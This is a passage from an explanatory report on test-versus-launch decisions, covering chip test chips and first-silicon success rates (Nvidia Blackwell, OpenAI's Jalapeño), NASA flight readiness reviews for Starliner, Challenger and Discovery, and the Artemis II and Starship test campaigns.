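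Shared wafers make test chips cheaper because the factory puts several customers' designs on one set of masks and divides the cost. If 20 designs share a $20 million set equally, each customer pays $1 million. However, customers get only a small number of chips and have to fit the factory's schedule.

Whether a test chip is worth its cost depends mostly on how uncertain the company is about the circuit. Suppose a test chip costs $2 million, a respin costs $30 million, and the test chip would reveal 80% of the flaws that lead to a respin. If a new circuit has a 20% chance of such a flaw, the test chip saves 0.2 × 0.8 × $30 million, or $4.8 million on average. If the company has used the circuit before and the chance is only 3%, the test chip saves about $0.7 million, less than it costs. If the test chip would also delay the main project, it would have to save more than $2 million to be worthwhile.

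Test chips leave out most of the finished chip, so engineers can't use them to check how its parts will work together. A small batch of test chips is also weak evidence about yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. If eight chips out of 20 work, the true yield could plausibly be anywhere between 19% and 64%.

### Blackwell: a working chip with a low yield

Nvidia had a yield problem with Blackwell, the generation of AI chips it unveiled in March 2024. On its earnings call that spring, Nvidia said Blackwell would start shipping in the second quarter, Quartz reported. In early August, there were reports that technical problems would delay the chips by three months or more, according to CRN's *Nvidia*.

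Later that month Nvidia confirmed that it had changed the Blackwell mask. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, wrote that the change was made "to improve production yield" and that the company had shipped samples to customers in the second quarter, according to Fierce Sensors. Nvidia expected production to grow from its fiscal fourth quarter, which began at the end of October. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said that the chip needed no functional changes.

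In October Huang told Reuters that the flaw was fixed. He said that the chip had worked but that a design flaw had kept the yield low, and that this was "100% Nvidia's fault" (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024). He credited TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chip, with helping production recover quickly.

A working sample shows that a chip design can work, but engineers need to test many more chips to learn what fraction will. A design can therefore pass every functional test and still be expensive to make. For example, if a wafer costs $15,000 and holds 60 large chips, each good chip costs about $357 when 70% of them work and $714 when only 35% do.

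When customers want more chips than the company can make, as Nvidia said they did, the main loss from low yield is missed sales rather than wasted silicon. If each chip in the example sells for $30,000, the lower yield loses 21 sales, or $630,000, on every wafer. New masks costing $10 million would pay for themselves after 16 wafers, so the company would have good reason to change them even though the chip already worked.

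How long the change delayed Blackwell depends on what counts as shipping. Reuters compared the new fourth-quarter date with Nvidia's earlier promise of the second quarter, which makes the delay about half a year. Fortune (2024) described the fourth quarter as the late end of a plan to begin shipments in the second half of the year. Nvidia shipped only samples in the second quarter. According to one report cited by CRN, the first Blackwell design slipped from the third quarter to the fourth, which is probably the fairest estimate of the delay to volume production. A one-quarter delay would be consistent with replacing the masks for only some of the chip's layers, although Nvidia didn't say how many it changed.

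Blackwell was also harder to schedule than a single chip. Huang said that a Blackwell computer needed seven new types of chip, all of which had to go into production at the same time. If each independently had a 90% chance of being ready on time, there would be about a 48% chance that all seven were.

The financial damage from the mask change is hard to isolate. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 75.1% in the quarter before it announced the change, but that figure covers all its products and predates volume production of Blackwell. Nvidia could also still sell Hopper, its previous generation of chips. Hopper drove that quarter's results, and the Nvidia *Earnings Call Transcript* records that the company expected to ship more Hopper chips in the second half of its financial year. The same delay would have hurt a company with no older product to sell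 more.

The Blackwell project didn't fail, so approving its tape-out was not a false go in the sense used so far. Nvidia expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in the first quarter of volume production. HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed* calls the flaw "pretty much a best-case scenario", since the chip worked and the repair was quick. Months of further simulation might not have found the flaw, because simulating the code doesn't show how a layout will behave in the factory.

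### How often the first version is good enough

Chip makers call it first-silicon success when a chip can go into production from its first manufacturing pass. The longest record of these successes comes from a survey that Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, has run since 2007, now every two years.

| Survey | First-silicon success | How Siemens found respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | about 30% | Industry lists |
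| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14% | A sample provider, with screening questions |
| 2026 | 5% | A sample provider, with screening questions |

The 2024 figure was already the lowest in two decades, according to Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024). Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on chips that need a tape-out and 284 worked on FPGAs, chips that engineers can reprogram after manufacture. Only about 16 of the 320 can have reported first-silicon success.

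The drop from 24% to 14% is hard to interpret because Siemens changed how it recruited survey respondents. Until 2022 it drew on lists that included members of its own training site, Verification Academy. The new method seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems, who may notice different kinds of failure. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against treating respondents from before and after the change as the same population. It adds that many people skipped certain questions in 2024, but that few did by 2026.

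The drop from 14% to 5% is better evidence, because Siemens recruited both groups in the same way. Chance would typically move a 5% result from 320 people by about two and a half points either way, much less than the nine-point drop. But the mix of projects could still have affected the result, as the mix of diseases did for Pfizer's success rate. The 2026 survey had an especially large number of participants working on processors and AI accelerators. If 5% of these complex chips and 25% of simpler ones succeed the first time, raising the share of complex chips in the sample from 50% to 80% would cut the average from 15% to 9%.

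Siemens sells verification tools, so it also gains when customers worry about verification. To limit bias, it hired an outside company, Wilson Research Group, to carry out the survey. But Siemens wrote the questions and analyzed the answers itself, according to its *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* (2020). This commercial interest is a reason for caution about the exact numbers, but it doesn't explain why they fell, since Siemens sold the same kind of tools when the rate was 30%.

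Most chips can still reach production even if only 5% are ready on the first pass. If each later pass had a 50% chance of success, for example, 88% of chips would be in production by the fourth pass. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another maker of design software, said that some large chip makers plan for as many as four respins. Companies that build chips for their own use often budget for a respin from the start.

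### Why the rate fell despite heavy verification

Verification takes roughly half of project time, yet the success rate has fallen and most projects run late. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), chief verification scientist Harry Foster rejects any single explanation and points to several changes that happened together, though Siemens doesn't claim to know the cause.

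More failures now come from the way the parts of a system interact. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes a chip that fails under real conditions even though each block is correct, the planned tests are complete and the software starts up in emulation. Logic errors remain a major cause of respins, alongside problems with built-in software, power, timing, safety and security. Different teams often check these separately.

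The number of possible interactions on a chip grows faster than the number of blocks. A design with 20 blocks has 190 pairs that might affect each other, and one with 60 blocks has 1,770, so a team that tripled its testing would cover a smaller share of the pairs.

Verification also can't make up for a bad specification. Schirrmeister attributed 70% of respins to design errors that arise when the specification changes and somebody misunderstands it. If the engineers who write the tests have the same misunderstanding, their tests won't catch the error.

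Teams are also stretched. Matt Graham of Cadence, another maker of design software, described companies that used to produce one chip every 18 months and now produce four or five a year without hiring to match. The share of projects behind schedule rose from about two-thirds historically to 75% in the 2024 survey.

Some of the decline may be deliberate, since first silicon is a very good test. Suppose a respin costs $30 million, takes six months and always solves the problem. A company can tape out now, with a 10% chance that the first chips are good enough, or spend four more months on verification and raise the chance to 40%.

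| | Tape out now | Verify for four more months |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay from respins | 5.4 months | 3.6 months |
| Extra verification | 0 | 4 months |
| Average total delay | 5.4 months | 7.6 months |
| Average cost of respins | $27 million | $18 million |

On average, taping out now gets the chip to market 2.2 months sooner than waiting but costs $9 million more in respins. It is the better choice if each month is worth more than about $4 million, even before counting the cost of the extra verification. If the extra verification produced the same improvement in only one month, waiting would be faster and cheaper. A company that chooses well could therefore have a low first-silicon success rate, and the survey can't distinguish such companies from those that missed their bugs.

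### OpenAI's first chip

OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running trained models rather than training them, shows that first-silicon success can be only loosely related to a chip's quality. In early 2025 Reuters reported that OpenAI expected to tape out its first chip by the middle of that year. Jalapeño taped out in November 2025, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

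OpenAI (2026) says its AI models helped take the chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start from when the team was hired. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, puts the usual time at 18 months to two years. He says in Tom's Hardware's *'This is how AI should be used'* that the team avoided complex features such as stacked chips. The team kept the standard industry tools for sign-off because it saw no real alternative.

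The first chips began working in May 2026, about six months after tape-out, which matches the Reuters estimate. By June, samples were running AI models in the lab at the intended speed and power. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as the Nvidia systems it was compared with. OpenAI supplied the figures, although SemiAnalysis watched some of the tests in the lab. OpenAI's simulator came within 5% of the measured hardware, so the team had a good estimate of performance before it had chips.

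By August a second version, B0, was already at the factory. Shan and colleagues expect it to deliver about 25% more performance per watt than the first version, A0, and to make it easier for engineers to trace what the chip is doing. Tom's Hardware suspects such a large gain means the new team overlooked something in A0. It could equally mean that OpenAI taped out early and planned to improve the design with what it learned. If B0 goes into mass production instead of A0, the project would count among the 95% without first-silicon success, even though A0 worked.

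OpenAI also built redundancy into the design, so that chips with some faulty cores from manufacturing defects are still usable. If a chip has 100 cores and each has a 1% chance of a defect, all 100 will work in only 37% of chips, but at least 98 will work in 92%. A design that needs only 98 cores can have a much higher yield without any improvement at the factory.

As of August, OpenAI was still testing whether the Jalapeño chip was ready for mass production. It planned to start using the chip in its data centers by the end of 2026, while Shan and colleagues expected most of the output in late 2027.

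Chip makers could treat first silicon as a test only if they could find its faults and pay for another pass without losing the market for the product.

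## Flight readiness reviews and the Starliner crew flight

Chip makers find many faults by switching on their first chips. NASA can't launch astronauts to learn whether their spacecraft is safe, so it tries to find out beforehand through a series of reviews that continues until minutes before launch.

### The reviews between design and launch

NASA projects commonly go through at least six reviews:

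| Review | What the reviewers ask |
|---|---|
| Preliminary requirements review | Has the team defined what the system must do? |
| Preliminary design review | Can the proposed design meet those requirements? |
| Critical design review | Is the detailed design complete enough to build? |
| Pre-shipment review | Is the finished hardware ready to leave the factory? |
| Design certification review | Do tests and analysis show that the design meets its requirements? |
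| Flight readiness review | Are this vehicle, its crew and the ground teams ready for this mission? |

NASA needs the last review before launch even for a certified design, because a technician may have fitted the wrong part or an earlier flight may have revealed a new fault.

NASA's Commercial Crew Program pays companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The companies design, build and operate the spacecraft, and NASA checks their evidence. NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021) requires a company to make its case twice, first to the program's managers and then to a board of senior NASA officials. The company has to show that it has dealt with earlier problems and that the vehicle is ready, and it has to list the remaining risks. NASA's offices then report on what they checked.

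Each office signs statements about the work it is responsible for, and a database links these statements to evidence. If an office can't sign a statement, it files an exception, which NASA has to resolve before the flight. An exception normally applies to only one mission. Work that has to wait for a later step, such as loading propellant, doesn't need an exception.

The senior board includes the managers of the crew program and the space station, the company's manager, the directors of three NASA centers, and the agency's chief engineer, safety officer and medical officer. The chair, who heads NASA's space operations, polls the members at the end. Each gives a recommendation for their own area and should also comment on other areas. The chair considers the answers but makes the final decision, so the poll isn't a vote.

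A member or anyone else in the program who disagrees can support the decision anyway or file a formal dissent. After a dissent, the program and the dissenter's organization present the agreed facts and both positions to higher management. The dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. If the chair decides to fly anyway, the record shows the dissent and which statement it concerned.

NASA's engineering, safety and medical officers, who report outside the program, confirm that the program has described the remaining risk properly and that the risk is reasonable. The program then accepts the risk, and the chair signs the statement that authorizes astronauts to fly. The officers can therefore object without being responsible for the schedule, although the program manager who recommends the flight is responsible for it.

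For rockets it buys through its launch services program, NASA also holds a final poll about five minutes before launch, and everyone has to answer "Go".

Most readiness reviews end in a unanimous "go". Engineers usually solve the technical problems before the meeting, according to *Getting to “Yes”* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013), an article in NASA's magazine. An outsider therefore can't tell from the poll whether the teams solved their problems or didn't raise them.

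### Starliner's two uncrewed flights

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first uncrewed test flight in December 2019. An error in the mission clock caused the guidance software to mistime an engine burn. The capsule fired its thrusters too much, entered the wrong orbit and used so much propellant that it could not reach the station. Ten thrusters also failed, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). Engineers found another software fault, which affected the burn that moves the discarded service module away from the capsule. The service module holds most of the thrusters. NASA labeled the flight a "high visibility close call" and announced that it would assess Boeing's workplace culture before a crew flew.

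In August 2021 Boeing called off the launch of a second test flight because 13 of the 24 valves that control the oxidizer, one of the two propellants, were stuck shut. It replaced the service module and launched the following May. Starliner reached the station this time, but three thrusters failed on the way. Foust (2022) reported in *Boeing’s commercial crew vehicle is finally (almost) ready for crew* that Steve Stich, who manages NASA's crew program, called the flight "extremely successful". The flight had met its goals, and Starliner has enough thrusters to dock without three of them, but thrusters had now failed on both flights.

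NASA's current administrator, Jared Isaacman, later wrote that investigators of the two flights often stopped at the immediate cause, applied a fix, or accepted the problem as an "unexplained anomaly", and that in some cases they got the immediate cause wrong.

If a thruster shuts down because its propellant gets too hot, the heat is the immediate cause. The root cause is whatever let the propellant overheat, such as a test program that never reproduced the heat of a real flight. Replacing that thruster would leave the others with the same weakness.

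### The approval to fly a crew

Tests before the 2019 flight showed that Starliner's thrusters could get hotter than their qualification limits. Qualification means testing hardware in conditions at least as harsh as those it will meet in flight, so engineers have little evidence of how a thruster will behave beyond those limits. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, NASA accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem, and the investigators concluded that this mischaracterized how severe the risk was.

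NASA can reasonably accept a risk if it knows roughly how large the risk is. With Starliner, it could not rely on spare thrusters, because they might all fail for the same reason, like AstraZeneca's seven back-up drugs. If five thrusters each have a 5% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all five will fail about once in three million flights. If a single source of heat can disable all five, they could all fail as often as once in 20 flights.

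Starliner also had a design flaw that nobody noticed until shortly before the crewed launch. NASA required the capsule to be able to leave orbit after any two failures in its propulsion system, but it couldn't. The flaw dated from early in development, according to SpaceQ (2026), so the earlier reviews had missed it.

The schedule left little time for such checks. The program went through more than 30 planned launch attempts, and over the five years before the crewed flight it was within six months of a planned launch date for 41 months, about two-thirds of the time. A team that always expects to launch within six months has little reason to start a year-long test, even if the launch later slips by two years. Each delay also added to the sunk cost, which makes it harder to refuse a launch late in the program.

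### Thruster failures in flight

Starliner launched on June 5, 2024, with the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As it approached the station, five thrusters shut down. The capsule could no longer move forward and had less control over its orientation. The crew and flight controllers got four of the five working again, and the capsule docked. The investigators supported the decision to keep trying, because backing away or returning to Earth at once could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew at greater risk.

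They thought some of the oxidizer had probably boiled and that Teflon parts in the valves had been squeezed out of shape, restricting the flow. Frequent firing commands from the guidance system probably added to the strain. Seven of the service module's eight helium lines also leaked. But Aerospace America reported that the root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown when NASA released the report, 20 months after the flight.

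The capsule stayed in space for 93 days instead of the planned 8 to 14, while engineers studied the data and tested thrusters on the ground. NASA brought it back empty in September 2024. Wilmore and Williams returned the following March in a Dragon capsule made by Boeing's competitor SpaceX.

During the descent, a thruster in the crew capsule also failed to fire. Only one remained to control movement around that axis, and the investigators concluded that losing it would have killed a crew. It kept working, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived. NASA's refusal to let them ride home in Starliner was still a good decision, even though it was a false stop if judged only by that outcome. Engineers couldn't predict how the thrusters would behave, and a few extra months on the station were a small burden compared with the loss of two lives.

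NASA's refusal to bring the crew home on Starliner would have had worse consequences if the agency had had no other capsule available. NASA wanted two crew providers partly to have a backup if either had a problem.

### What the investigators found

In February 2025 NASA appointed an independent team to investigate, and its members interviewed 66 people. They finished in November 2025, before Isaacman took office, and he released the 312-page report on February 19, 2026, with many technical details blacked out. The team named three organizational causes:

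- NASA took a hands-off approach to the contract, so it didn't know enough about the spacecraft to judge whether it was safe.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and the thrusters operated outside the range for which they had been qualified.
- The crew program wanted two successful providers, and accepted more risk to get them.

NASA's rules were only partly to blame for the first cause. Under its 2021 plan, NASA was supposed to examine a system more closely if it had failed unexpectedly in earlier use, and Starliner's thrusters had failed that way on both earlier flights.

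NASA also had a good reason to want two providers, but this gave it a stake in Boeing's success. Witnesses described a belief that the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Isaacman said in NASA's announcement that the agency had let the goal of having two providers influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission. A second provider is only useful as a backup if its spacecraft is safe, so lowering the standard to keep Boeing in the program undermined the reason for having two.

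The arguments grew worse while Wilmore and Williams were on the station. Interviewees described yelling in meetings, and one compared opposing the majority to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, although the rules require the company to show it is ready. Scientific American's *NASA says a litany of failures led to 2024 Boeing Starliner astronaut stranding* reports that staff outside the program and Boeing felt especially excluded. NASA's rules let anyone file a formal dissent, but people are less likely to do so if they expect managers to dismiss them.

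The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that 10 of 100 spacecraft have a dangerous fault. By the time of the review, engineers have proved that six of the 10 are unsafe and that 60 of the other 90 are safe. They can't yet tell whether the remaining 34 are safe.

| Rule | Dangerous spacecraft that fly | Sound spacecraft held back |
|---|---|---|
| Fly unless engineers prove it unsafe | 4 | 0 |
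| Hold unless engineers prove it safe | 0 | 30 |

The second rule holds back 30 sound spacecraft to stop four dangerous ones from launching. This trade can make sense in spaceflight because a held spacecraft can fly later, while launching a dangerous one can kill its crew. It would be a poor trade for a drug company if every hold ended a project.

Hindsight may have affected the interviews, as it may have affected AstraZeneca's questionnaires, and Isaacman was criticizing decisions made under earlier administrators. But the test results from before 2019, the thruster failures on both uncrewed flights and the missed design flaw don't depend on anyone's memory.

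### The mishap classification and Boeing's response

NASA did not at first classify the flight as a mishap, partly out of concern for the program's reputation. In February 2026 it declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious class. That class includes the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, but also any accident that causes more than $2 million in damage or an unexpected loss of control. Starliner's costs were about a hundred times the financial threshold.

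The classification requires an independent investigation, whereas the crew program had at first investigated itself. It also puts the flight in NASA's mishap database, where engineers on later projects can find it. If a program leaves its near-disasters out of the record, the failure rate will look lower than it is. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said that an earlier declaration would also have made it much clearer who was responsible for deciding how the crew should return.

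Boeing did not dispute the findings. It said that it had made "substantial progress" on the technical problems and "significant cultural changes" that matched the report, and that it remained committed to NASA's goal of having two providers. NASASpaceflight observed that the statement did not address Isaacman's criticism of the leadership. Much of that criticism concerned NASA, which Isaacman held responsible for accepting the vehicle and launching the crew. He said that NASA would not put another crew on Starliner until it had understood and corrected the causes and fully qualified the propulsion system.

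### The Challenger launch decision

NASA had seen the burden of proof reversed before, with far worse results. The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The contractor Morton Thiokol had built the shuttle's booster rockets in sections and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. In freezing weather, the seals in one joint failed, and hot gas burned through.

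In a teleconference with NASA on the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold rubber might not seal in time, and the company recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately, during which its managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission investigating the accident that they had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe. The commission also found that the senior officials who approved the launch in the final poll had never heard about the original recommendation against it.

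The engineers' case looked weak partly because people had compared only the seven earlier flights on which the joints' O-rings were damaged. Four had launched at 53°F to 63°F and three at 70°F to 75°F, so damage seemed to happen at any temperature. The comparison left out the 16 flights without damage, all of which had launched at 66°F or above.

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
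|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the full data to estimate the risk of a catastrophic joint failure. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F, the temperature they used for Challenger's launch, and about 2% at 60°F. The 13% figure is rough because no shuttle had flown in such cold, but it would have been enough to justify waiting for warmer weather.

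In a 1996 book, the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision to launch Challenger back over several years. The original design did not allow for any O-ring damage, so the first damaged ring was a warning. Engineers studied it and concluded that the joint still had a safety margin, and the shuttle kept returning safely. Later damage then seemed normal, and people accepted a little more of it each time. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, managers mostly followed the rules, so stricter obedience would not have prevented the accident.

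Safe returns were weak evidence that the joint was safe. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be about 38%.

Something similar may have happened with Starliner, whose thrusters had failed on two flights that both landed safely. The cases differ in that Boeing had flown Starliner only twice, and the engineers had test results that pointed directly to the heat problem. Under NASA's rules, an exception normally covers only one mission, so someone has to decide again before each flight. This protects the crew only if someone also looks at the evidence again. In 1985, NASA made O-ring damage a formal bar to launch, then waived the bar for six flights in a row.

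### Reviews that test readiness

A month before the shuttle Discovery flew in March 2009, NASA held a review that could easily have ended like the Challenger teleconference. On the previous shuttle flight, a fragment had broken off a hydrogen flow valve, and Discovery used the same kind of valve. Engineers didn't know how likely another valve was to break, or whether a fragment could puncture a hydrogen line. NASA wanted to launch before mid-March to avoid a conflict with a Russian mission to the station.

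The first review, on February 3, left these questions open. A second, on February 20, lasted nearly 14 hours, and some safety margin figures were still missing. During the meeting, an engineer took a phone call from a test site, then told a room of more than a hundred people that the impact tests had used fragments that were too soft. Good results from those tests therefore no longer showed that the pipes were safe.

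Bill Gerstenmaier, who chaired the review, described the problems a delay would cause for the station and the shuttle schedule. Some people took this as pressure to approve, others as useful context. He then gave the groups 40 minutes to confer and polled them. The engineering and safety organizations and some center directors said they had no adequate case for flying, and NASA put off the launch.

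Over the next two weeks, engineers developed a way to find cracks in the valves with electric currents. Microscopes could detect small cracks only after the valve was polished, which made it unfit to fly. The engineers also found that small cracks grew slowly, so a valve that passed the new inspection should last at least one flight. NASA approved the launch at a third review on March 6, and Discovery flew safely on March 15.

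Kohut and Cohen were writing for a NASA publication, whose editors had reason to choose a case in which the agency behaved well. Nobody knows whether Discovery would have been lost without the delay, so the delay might have been a false stop. But it lasted less than four weeks, and NASA learned something about every valve it still had.

In both 1986 and 2009, managers wanted to keep to schedule and engineers had incomplete data. In 1986, managers answered for the engineers during Thiokol's break, and the engineers' objection never reached the top officials. In 2009, the engineering and safety groups gave their own answers directly to the chair, who agreed that the uncertainty was a reason to wait.

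The 2009 delay was also useful because the engineers had a specific question to answer before the next review. Starliner's launch date moved many times while the thruster heat problem stayed unresolved, so the delays alone did not make the flight safer. A review tests readiness if its members have decided what evidence would stop the launch and are willing to move the date when they lack the evidence they need. If the date is fixed and they only look for reasons to accept the remaining problems, the review confirms the schedule without testing readiness.

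A flight readiness review can keep an unsafe spacecraft on the ground only if the program has to prove the spacecraft is safe and people who aren't responsible for the schedule can refuse to approve the flight.

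## Ground tests or test flights: Artemis II and Starship

A readiness review is limited to the evidence engineers have collected. They can test a new rocket on the ground until they expect a flight to succeed, or launch early and learn from what breaks. NASA relied mainly on ground tests for Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. SpaceX chose early launches for Starship, the world's biggest rocket. According to Fortune (2024), the company accepts the risk that its test rockets will explode so that its engineers get flight experience sooner.

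### Artemis II's fueling rehearsals

NASA hoped to launch Artemis II in February 2026. Its Space Launch System (SLS) rocket burns liquid hydrogen, which leaks easily and can explode if enough of it collects. Early that month, controllers held a wet dress rehearsal, filling the tanks and practicing the countdown without lighting the engines. Hydrogen leaked faster than NASA allows, so the team cut the rehearsal short, and NASA moved the launch to March.

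A second rehearsal ended successfully on February 19. Two days later, engineers couldn't get helium to flow properly to the upper stage, which uses it to pressurize its propellant tanks. NASA (2026) reported that the helium system had worked during both rehearsals. The fault appeared only in routine work afterward, so the successful rehearsal had not shown that the rocket was ready. NASA gave up the March launch window and rolled the rocket back to its assembly building on February 25.

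Engineers there removed the connection that feeds helium into the rocket and built a test setup to imitate it. Dicht reports in *Artemis II Passes Flight Readiness Review* that high pressure could push a seal out of place and block the flow. The engineers took out that seal and redesigned another to do its job. Together, the hydrogen and helium faults delayed the launch by about two months, but they destroyed nothing, and engineers could examine the faulty part in a laboratory.

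NASA decided against a third rehearsal. Lori Glaze, who led its exploration programs, said that each fueling shortens the tanks' life and that a rehearsal would use up launch days in April. The decision carried some risk, because NASA thought the first trip to the launch pad might have caused some of the hydrogen leaks, and the rocket now had to make that trip again. But controllers had to fill the tanks on launch day anyway, so they would probably notice a new leak before the engines lit.

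At the flight readiness review on March 11 and 12, every team polled "go". Wattles reports in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* that the managers left time for dissent and nobody objected. Outside critics were less satisfied, mainly with the heat shield of the Orion crew capsule. The shield on Artemis I, an uncrewed flight in 2022, came back with unexpected cracks and divots. NASA spent more than a year studying the damage, then kept a similar shield and changed the capsule's return path to reduce the risk. Some critics called this inadequate.

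Artemis II launched on April 1, 11 minutes after its first window opened. It passed about 4,070 miles from the Moon on April 6 and landed in the Pacific on April 10. The safe return doesn't settle the argument about the heat shield, just as the shuttle's safe flights before Challenger didn't prove that its joints were sound.

### How NASA described the risk

After the review, John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, declined to give a single probability of failure. He said of such numbers, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality". Such estimates involve guesswork, and SLS had flown only once. Before Artemis I, NASA had put the chance of losing the capsule at 1 in 125.

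Honeycutt did give a rough range, saying the mission was probably "not 1 in 50" but also "not 1 in 2 like we were on the first flight". He seems to have meant the chance that something would go wrong, so his range runs from 2% to 50%. He was right that one flight can't support a precise figure, but a narrower range with stated assumptions would have made it easier to check whether the risk was acceptable.

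NASA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, had just published a report on the planned Moon landings. According to SpaceQ (2026), the report lists NASA's loss-of-crew thresholds as 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for a whole Artemis mission. A threshold is the most risk NASA will accept, so 1 in 30 is not a forecast for Artemis II, which didn't land. If five missions each carried that much risk, the chance of losing at least one crew would be about 16%. The limit is still high compared with the space shuttle's record of two crews lost in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

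Orion has an escape system that can pull the capsule away from a failing rocket, so launch failures can be much more common than crew deaths. If one launch in ten failed and the escape system saved the crew nine times out of ten, about one launch in 100 would kill the crew.

### How often new rockets fail

Honeycutt took his "1 in 2" from the history of new rockets. Burnett, in *NASA officials say Artemis II remains on track for April launch*, quotes him as saying that "one out of two is successful". In 2023, nine new rockets or new versions made their first flights, and three succeeded. If each had an even chance, three or fewer would succeed about a quarter of the time, so the result is compatible with Honeycutt's figure, though it suggests that the true rate could be lower.

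Nine flights are a small sample, and they are not all alike. One success, Ceres-1S, was a sea-launched version of a rocket that had already flown. One failure was Starship, which SpaceX launched mainly to see whether it would clear the pad. Excluding both, two of the remaining seven flights succeeded.

Artemis II was the second flight of SLS, so the first-flight success rate is too pessimistic for it. Suppose half of new rocket designs succeed 90% of the time and the other half succeed 10% of the time. Half of all first flights would then succeed. Of the rockets that succeeded, 90% would have the more reliable design, so 82% of that group's second flights would succeed. Honeycutt therefore had good reason to say that Artemis II was in a better position than a new rocket.

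Only many more flights could show how reliable SLS is. Being 95% confident that a rocket fails less than once in 50 flights requires about 150 successes in a row, and SLS flew twice in 40 months. SpaceX's Falcon 9 family, by comparison, had 717 full successes in 720 launches by the end of November 2026.

This is the main weakness of NASA's approach. Jared Isaacman has complained that SLS has the lowest flight rate of any vehicle NASA has designed. Astronomy's *Artemis 2 inches closer to launch after helium fix* (2026) reports that he canceled several planned upgrades and committed NASA to a lunar mission every year from 2028. Keeping the design the same makes each flight better evidence about the next.

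### Starship's 15 test flights

Starship has two stages, a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage called the ship. SpaceX wants to reuse both, so it has built a launch tower with mechanical arms that catch them as they come down. No one has flown on the rocket yet. By early December 2026 it had made 15 test flights:

| Version | Flights | Ships that came down under control | Boosters that came down under control |
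|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (April 2023 to November 2024) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 (January to October 2025) | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 (May to November 2026) | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Flight 14, on September 28, 2026, was the first to reach orbit and released 26 working Starlink internet satellites. Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reports that the next flight lasted 22.5 hours and ended on November 14 with the tower catching the ship.

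Five of the 15 flights failed outright. SpaceX leads the investigation of each failure and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, oversees it, so the explanations below are mostly SpaceX's own. FAA (2023) describes the changes made after the first flight, Australian Aviation's *Raptor engine failure caused Starship explosion* gives the cause of the Flight 8 failure, and Dinner's *SpaceX completes investigation into recent Starship failures* (2025) covers Flight 9.

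| Flight | Lost | Probable cause | What SpaceX changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole rocket | Engine failures, then loss of steering | 63 corrective actions, including new hardware and a stronger launch pad |
| 2 | Booster | Blocked filter in the oxygen supply | 17 corrective actions for the flight |
| 2 | Ship | Fire that cut off communications | Part of the same 17 |
| 7 | Ship | Vibration that caused propellant leaks and a fire | Fuel lines, propellant temperature, thrust and venting |
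| 8 | Ship | Hardware failure in a center engine | Tighter engine bolts after test firings |
| 9 | Ship | Failed part in the system that pressurizes the fuel tank | New part, tested to ten times its service life |
| 9 | Booster | Propellant line burst during a deliberately steep descent | Gentler descent angle |

SpaceX also lost stages on flights that otherwise went as planned. On Flight 3, the booster lit too few engines for its landing and the ship rolled out of control as it reentered the atmosphere. The boosters on Flights 12 and 13 hit the sea at high speed, again because too few engines were running. On Flight 15, the booster ran low on fuel and came down in the sea instead of returning to the tower.

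Success with one version of Starship was only partial evidence about the next. All three ships from Flights 4 to 6 came down under control, but the redesigned ship failed on its first three flights. Fixing the known faults wasn't enough either. Before Flight 9, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, put the chance that engineers had solved the earlier problems at 80%, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches first flight-proven Super Heavy booster, loses control of Starship mid-flight* (2025). The ship got past the point where the previous two had failed, but then lost control because of a different fault.

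### Could ground tests have found the faults?

SpaceX ran ground tests before Flight 7 but missed the vibration that destroyed the ship. The vibration was several times stronger in flight than in testing, according to a company statement in SatNews' *New year. New ship. New lessons* (2025). Afterward, engineers tried to recreate it by firing the next ship's engines on the ground for 60 seconds, at several thrust levels and with three arrangements of the fuel lines. At a test site, they also reproduced the failure of the part that broke on Flight 9.

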